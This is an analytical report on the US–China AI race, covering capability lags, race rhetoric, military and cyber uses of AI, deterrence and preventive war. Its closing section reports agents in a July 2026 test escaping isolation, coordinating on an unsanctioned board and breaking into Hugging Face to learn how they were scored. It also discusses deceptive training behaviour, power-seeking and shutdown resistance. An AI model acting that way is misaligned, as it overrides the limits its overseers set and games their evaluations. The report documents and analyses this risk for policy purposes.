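Outsiders can't observe the discussions that would settle the question. Thorbecke (2025) reports in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi in February 2025 and had not appeared in public again by November. In the United States, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said bluntly in private that every move was meant to keep China from winning. A researcher who read only the administration's published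 texts could have missed this, and a reader of Chinese policy texts could likewise miss what officials there say in private.

But secrecy is not evidence of a hidden programme, though it does mean that nobody outside China's leadership could fully disprove claims such as Altman's. The most defensible conclusion is that China has no visible state programme to reach superintelligence first, although its leaders may still want one.

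### Race talk and American AI regulation

Talk of an AI race can affect domestic law even if it misdescribes China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the common argument that states should remove safety rules because extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind this argument and rejects each one.

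- **Speed produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead lasts months, not years.
- **Safety rules slow developers down a lot.** He argues that clear rules can encourage investment, because companies know what they will be liable for.
- **A lead adds more to security than the lost safeguards take away.** He expects weaker rules to help hostile states spread disinformation and, later, to help small groups make biological weapons.

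The reply about speed can also support the opposite conclusion, because a country whose rival is only months behind could lose its lead through a delay of a few months. The reply about the cost of rules is also uncertain, since much of the research Abiri relies on concerns environmental regulation. A strict rule on AI could cause a much longer delay than a limit on exhaust fumes, which car makers know how to measure, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe.

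American companies and politicians have used this argument against several state laws. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China". Advertisements used the same argument. The ban never became law, and the Trump administration later tried to limit state regulation through an executive order, which CSET researchers have analysed.

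It is hard to tell how much the talk of China contributed to these efforts. Companies that operate nationwide have an obvious reason to oppose 50 different sets of rules, and would probably have done so without a foreign rival. Sometimes the argument came after the decision. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and his AI adviser David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. R1's success can justify the decision in hindsight, but it came too late to have caused it.

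A statement by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth is stronger evidence than a lobbyist's advertisement. When he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems, he said that military AI would be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made the decision himself and gave the rivalry as his reason for accepting a safety risk, though he may have had other reasons too.

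People have also used the same frame to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted to win by keeping advanced chips from China. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling chips more widely. Anthropic favoured tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called such controls misguided, but both said their approach would help America win. So believing in a race doesn't determine which policies a government chooses, and companies can use that belief to argue for the policies that suit them.

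Framing AI as a race may also weaken supporters of regulation in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but race talk in one country could plausibly weaken caution in another in this way.

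### The case that the competition is real

Many analysts think these criticisms miss the point. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that officials are right to worry about China's military and economic advantage. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he adds the moral argument that AI's ethical character matters because AI will shape more and more of human experience.

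People who think a lead in AI could become permanent care less about China's present intentions than about its ability to catch up. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect an intelligence explosion, so they think a delay of a few months could be decisive even if China isn't racing today. Aschenbrenner, for instance, expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later.

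Supporters of racing more often argue, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes, that American restraint would achieve nothing because China would race anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against both this claim and the critics' argument that the race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. China doesn't seem to have launched a crash programme yet, even though American politicians have warned of a race since 2017.

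The practical disagreement is narrower than the language suggests. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race but agree that an American lead is worth having and protecting through investment in chips, data centres and electricity. They object to treating that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre's think tank, takes a tougher line. CNAS (2025) advised the US government to talk less about AI's risks abroad and to expect little progress with China on catastrophic ones. But it also recommended more diplomacy on military AI, AI in nuclear command and, "more discreetly", AI safety.

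## Measurements of who leads in AI and by how much

The United States leads in AI models, compute and investment, but China leads in electricity and industrial robots, and neither country makes most of the world's best chips. Both supporters and critics of racing usually assume that the United States leads in AI.

### The state of play in late 2026

The best models are American. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. A week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

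The strongest Chinese model is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives it 55 points on its own index, a score that ranked fourth in the world when the model was released. The best closed model was then three points ahead, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By December 4, after new American releases, the gap had grown to 11 to 12 points, EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

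Figures for the other scales are older.

| Scale and measure | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: share of known AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | About 10% in total |
| Chip making: share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips, 2022 (forecast for 2032) | 0% (28%) | 0% (2%) | Taiwan 69% (47%), South Korea 31% (9%) |
| Electricity generated, 2024, in terawatt-hours | About 4,400 | About 10,000 | EU about 2,700, India about 2,000 |
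| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | UK $4.5 billion |
| Talent: where the top fifth of AI researchers worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% | No other country close |
| Adoption: share of working-age people using AI, late 2025 | 28% | 16% | United Arab Emirates 64%, France 44%, India 16% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | Europe 85,000, India 9,000 |

The sources, in row order, are Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, the energy think tank Ember, Stanford's AI Index, the think tank MacroPolo, Microsoft, and the International Federation of Robotics.

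Some of these numbers are not very reliable. Pilz and colleagues found only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at one leading conference, so it missed people whose employers no longer let them publish. Microsoft relied heavily on data about its own products, which may be a poor guide to China.

An advantage in one input can also be useless without another. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but spare power doesn't help developers who can't get chips. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones 25%. The American lead in talent depends partly on immigration, since 47% of the researchers in MacroPolo's sample came from China and 18% from the United States.

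Europe's strongest position is in chip making, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Gulf states have money and energy, and the United Arab Emirates is planning a very large data-centre campus with American partners but will need American chips to fill it. India has many engineers and users but no model near the frontier.

### How to calculate a lag in months

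A country's lag is the number of days since the leading country first released a model that scored at least as high as the lagging country's current best model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026. K3 scored 157.33 on the ECI in the data used in September by Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to pass that score, with 158.55 on March 5. That was 133 days before K3, so China was about 4.4 months behind when K3 came out.

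K3's score is an estimate, with a 90% range from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exactly right, the lag could be from 2.8 months, if K3's score is at the top of that range, to 7.1 months, if it is at the bottom.

Lags can also change suddenly. On July 15 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China was 7.1 months behind. K3 cut the lag by almost three months overnight. The lag then grows by one day each day until the next Chinese advance.

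These jumps encourage dramatic headlines, such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. But by the same calculation, a Chinese model had come closer in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 34 days behind OpenAI's o1, and the gap later widened again. Epoch AI's own analysis, which used older scores, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

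Other regions are much further behind. The best European model in the September data, Medium 3.5 from the French company Mistral, was about 16 months behind when it was released in April 2026. But Europe has a share in the frontier through Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI lists as both American and British. The only Gulf developer in the data, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, last appears in 2024, and no Indian developer appears.

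### Why estimates differ

Governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The middle column of the table shows the results of applying the method above to Epoch AI's scores.

| Chinese model | Lag at release on Epoch AI's index | Government result |
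|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8.5 months | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6.9 months | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 months | Far behind on hacking, no overall figure (UK AISI and CAISI) |

When an independent group and the US government have both estimated the overall gap, their estimates agree to within about a month. Most disagreement about its size therefore comes from people comparing different Chinese models or using different tests.

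CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves it is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

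DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. The company chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included unpublished tests, which are harder to prepare for. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

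K3's benchmark results could support a claim that China was ahead, level or behind, depending on which US model it is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

The gap also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, the best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 tasks on average, and K3 did so in none.

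Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also estimated how far open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, lag in hacking ability. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has stayed about the same, since Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June. That fits Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026.

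Public rankings usually leave out models that companies have not released. RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) noted that the rankings in which K3 did well excluded Anthropic's Mythos. CAISI tested a preview version of Mythos, which scored 57 on a hacking benchmark, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Counting unreleased models would probably lengthen the American lead, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

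### Copying from American models

A developer can also shorten its lag by distillation, which means training its model on a better model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and argues that K3's poor hacking results support the charge. Distillation may produce such results because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer useful answers to copy. But a company that trained its own model mainly on ordinary programming could also get poor hacking results.

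Moonshot has replied that K3's gains came mainly from its own changes to the model's architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had by then tightened their defences against distillation. However, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. It would therefore have inherited any capabilities K3 had gained through distillation, which weakens 佘's point.

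In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks distillation was clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it. He points out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend. Moonshot made K3 unusually large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and bigger models usually perform better.

How much of China's AI progress is copied matters most to people who want the United States to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it built with its own compute, people and data and those it derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If most of its progress is derived, China would slow down when the United States did, but if most is homegrown, the United States would soon lose its lead by pausing. Gan's model of a pause assumed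 the first case. Measuring China's lag in months can't show which case is right.

### What the lead rests on

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, but that may not be why their models are ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated this compute.

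Older estimates also suggest that compute alone doesn't decide who leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, roughly 120 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 came out four months earlier and scored only about two points higher. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 12 times as much compute.

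Better algorithms and more compute can partly substitute for each other. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the compute needed to match an old result falls about sixfold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a follower who knew all the leader's current methods but had half the compute would be about 4.6 months behind, and one with a tenth of the compute would be about 15 months behind. This calculation ignores growth in the leader's compute, but it shows how a country could stay within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips.

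Because AI methods spread more easily than chips, a lead in compute could last longer than a lead in ideas. Compute also helps researchers find new ideas, because they learn which ones work by running experiments. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with more compute could keep finding new methods while rivals copied its old ones. Those rivals would then lag by a fairly steady several months, which is roughly the pattern since 2023.

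*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. These restrictions may already be a test of this account. If Chinese developers keep pace without the restricted chips or distillation, homegrown ideas must matter more than many American officials think.

### AI that speeds up AI research

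A lead could also grow if the best models helped build their successors. Anthropic has published the strongest evidence that models are helping in this way. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, it said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Writing code faster also speeds up research less if researchers are waiting for chips.

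Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October that its own AI progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect grew quickly or Kavukcuoglu used a looser definition.

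Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that AI can replace researchers yet. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

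The ECI itself might show an acceleration. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above that trend, at the top of the range Epoch AI expected for the next leading model. This could be the start of faster progress, or Fable 5.2 could just be an unusually good model.

During an acceleration, a lag in months would be misleading because it could grow much more slowly than the gap in scores. Suppose the leader is five points ahead and both countries gain 14 points a year, which makes the lag 4.3 months. If AI doubled the leader's speed but not the follower's, the gap after a year would be 19 points, nearly four times as large. The lag would less than double, to 8.1 months, because the faster leader would have passed the follower's score more recently.

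### Several races at once

China may not be trying to win on the measure where it is behind. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on Chinese industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led the country's developers to compete in other ways.

One measure of AI leadership is the spread of cheap, open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign competitors. More users lead to faster improvement, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, the most for any family of models. Luong argues that this strategy also strengthens China's position in industry, where the country already installs more robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

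CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

China may also benefit from having many strong AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Near the frontier, though, the United States has more developers. In Epoch AI's September data, five American developers had a model that scored above 155, compared with three Chinese ones. Most of China's strong developers make slightly weaker models, which may be good enough for most factories and offices.

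What counts as leading in AI depends on the purpose of the measurement. If an intelligence explosion is possible, the leader is the country with the best unreleased models and the most compute for research, even if few people use its products. For economic growth, how widely companies use AI may matter more than who invented it.

A lead in AI gives a country power over other states only if they couldn't manage without its products. Popular open-weight models can spread a country's standards and attract customers, but its government can't switch off copies that foreigners have already downloaded. The Netherlands and Taiwan build no frontier models, but by this measure they have a stronger position than most countries that do, because nobody can yet replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chip factories.

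## Military advantage: field reports and strategic analysis

Armed forces already use AI to find and hit targets, but most of the states that have gained from it on the battlefield do not build the best models.

### AI on the battlefield

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used their war to develop AI that recognises targets and steers drones. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a deputy defence minister in 2024. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, carries small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last phase of its flight. Kempkey and colleagues, who collected these examples, add that neither side had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

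The Ukrainian figure shows that the army uses AI widely, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps. It comes from a government at war and counts detections rather than hits. It also doesn't indicate how many detections were false or how many targets human analysts would have found anyway.

The evidence about who benefits is better. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is among the leaders in AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the related example of Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it adopted drones early.

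Drone technology has also spread quickly. According to Kempkey and colleagues, China supplies about 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran used lessons from Ukraine in weapons that later reached the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. In Mexico, drone attacks by cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. But much of what spreads is parts, designs and piloting skill. Kempkey and colleagues say that groups such as the cartels have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI.

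A 2026 RAND assessment that Kempkey and colleagues cite suggests that cheap autonomous weapons may make quantity more valuable, which would favour large industrial powers. Small states can buy drones but can't build millions of them, so the spread of drones doesn't make all states equally strong.

Drones may also make conquest harder. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to very heavy losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles. Fearon similarly expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. If he is right, even a country with a large lead in military AI would struggle to capture territory, although later weapons could reverse this.

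### Cyberattack and defence in 2026

A lead in AI can become useful much sooner in cyberspace, because hacking needs no factories. American models do best in hacking tests, but open-weight models are only months behind, and criminals already use them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

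Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose more than sevenfold. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic described how its Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it. A state that found such a flaw in a system already in use could keep it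 secret and exploit it until someone else noticed. A lead of a few months is therefore probably worth more in hacking than in drone warfare.

Defensive measures can also cause disruption. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were rushing to patch flaws AI had found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed this patching for an outage at the National Security Agency.

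### Armies that depend on companies

A country whose companies have the best models doesn't necessarily have an army that can use them. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Fearon, expects governments to keep getting their most capable AI from the private sector. For simplicity, he assumes that companies will generally cooperate with their own governments, but notes that other kinds of crisis are possible if they don't.

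Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear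 the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The United States has several other developers near the frontier, so losing one supplier need not harm its armed forces much. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control of its models after selling access to them. Foreign armies have even more reason to worry, since either the company or the American government could cut off their access.

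### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

AI has not so far come close to giving any side a decisive strategic advantage in war. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes one possible form of such an advantage, a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and outperform anything the enemy had.

To gain such an advantage, a state would have to lead in AI, turn that lead into much faster research, use the research to defeat nuclear deterrence, and act before its rivals caught up. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of all four succeeding would be 24%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and an intelligence explosion would raise several of them at once. But the view that winning the AI race means ruling the world depends on all four being high.

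Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the size of a state's lead matters, since it may need to be many steps ahead. The United States leads by only months, and spies could shorten that lead. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means a company could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that quick fixes could raise it to 4 or 5 within a few months.

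However, a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it and skilled people to improve it, and has to steal again when the leader builds a better one. During an intelligence explosion, a month-old copy might already be far behind. Espionage is therefore a better reason to doubt a lead that grows slowly than one that grows suddenly.

Turning faster research into usable weapons also takes time. Fearon adds that people would disagree about thousands of small decisions while building the factories and training the soldiers. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient. That might be China, which installs far more industrial robots than the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Even at that speed, rivals would have some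 time to respond to a weapon that had to be built in factories, though perhaps not to a software weapon.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States, can deter an American invasion. Fearon argues that AI could end this protection only by enabling either a disarming first strike, which destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, or a nearly perfect defence. He considers both unlikely.

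A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. It also couldn't be confident in the 99%, because it couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions.

The defender could respond in several ways:

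- **Hiding.** It could add decoys. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
- **Protecting its command systems.** It could disconnect them from other networks more rigorously and combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. Better mathematics can't break a truly random code that is used only once, so this precaution would help even if AI found flaws in ordinary encryption.
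- **Avoiding missile defences.** It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he argues that if we assume AI can do anything, we can't have a useful discussion of policy. He adds that it wouldn't make sense to race for such powers, because nobody could trust their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

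Fearon's argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons and deploy them well, or that have a reliable ally that does. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or less important territory from a nuclear one. A country that leads in AI could therefore become much stronger against most of the world without being able to dominate China, Russia or the United States.

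AI could also make nuclear deterrence less stable without ever making a disarming strike possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that states afraid of such a strike might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if their fear was unfounded. That would make false alarms more dangerous. According to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and staff had to assess each one before they could rule out an attack.

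Fearon largely agrees. He thinks mutual fear in a crisis is more likely to cause nuclear war than a planned first strike, and he acknowledges that some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. For example, a missile that needs no contact with its operators after launch is safe from hackers, but its operators can't recall it.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If leaders believed that a rival was close to a decisive advantage, they might try to sabotage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat to keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The options range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

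Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled the idea on mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation is supposed to stop either side from attacking. But retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its AI, so a government has to know what its rival is building and how close it is to finishing.

It is hard to find out how advanced a rival's AI is, because a data centre can have many purposes. Brundage adds that a country may operate data centres abroad, and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. There is also no agreed level of capability at which an attack would be justified. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government could wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, fire missiles at it and risk a nuclear war.

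Better security could make such an escalation more likely. Companies need to keep out foreign hackers and saboteurs to protect their models from theft. But if the companies succeeded, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, missiles would be the only credible threat left. States already rarely manage to do severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even during wars.

Deterrence also depends on what each government believes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Near-total disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. If Chinese leaders found Fearon's argument convincing, they would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre, and American leaders would have less reason to fear that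 they might.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think MAIM deserves study, because a slower race would leave more time for safety research. They note that a race without MAIM could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they can't say which is riskier. But MAIM would probably work only for a while, because as hardware and algorithms improve, states will eventually be able to build dangerous AI without huge data centres that others can find and attack.

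Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. Brundage would keep the threat of force for extreme cases and allow only a coalition to make it, and only against a state that had broken agreed safety standards. States would then at least know in advance what might provoke an attack.

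### Preventive attack

A state that is already ahead might also start a war to stop its rivals from catching up. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines three scenarios in which AGI might tempt states to attack. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with AGI might expect to win with few losses, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent. No state has fought a war over AI, so this conclusion is a judgement about scenarios rather than an estimate from past cases.

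Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips are made there.

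The danger therefore depends partly on whether leaders believe that AGI would change the balance of power. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely, but that not telling them seems crazy too.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state racing to superintelligence risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of its own AI. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks. At most one state can win, and it may not be the one that started ahead. War could start through miscalculation if each side thinks it is stronger.

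The new danger is that people could lose control of AI. Developers can reward an AI for behaving as they want, but they often can't tell why it behaves that way. An AI with a goal its developers didn't intend may behave well in training and then act differently once people rely on it. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable AI might seek them and resist being switched off. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

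AI systems already break rules to score well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. This is evidence that developers can't yet reliably control their agents, but not that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

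A race would make these problems harder to solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI developed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation before the next arrived. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a government that feels unable to stop. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing down would delay some safety research too.

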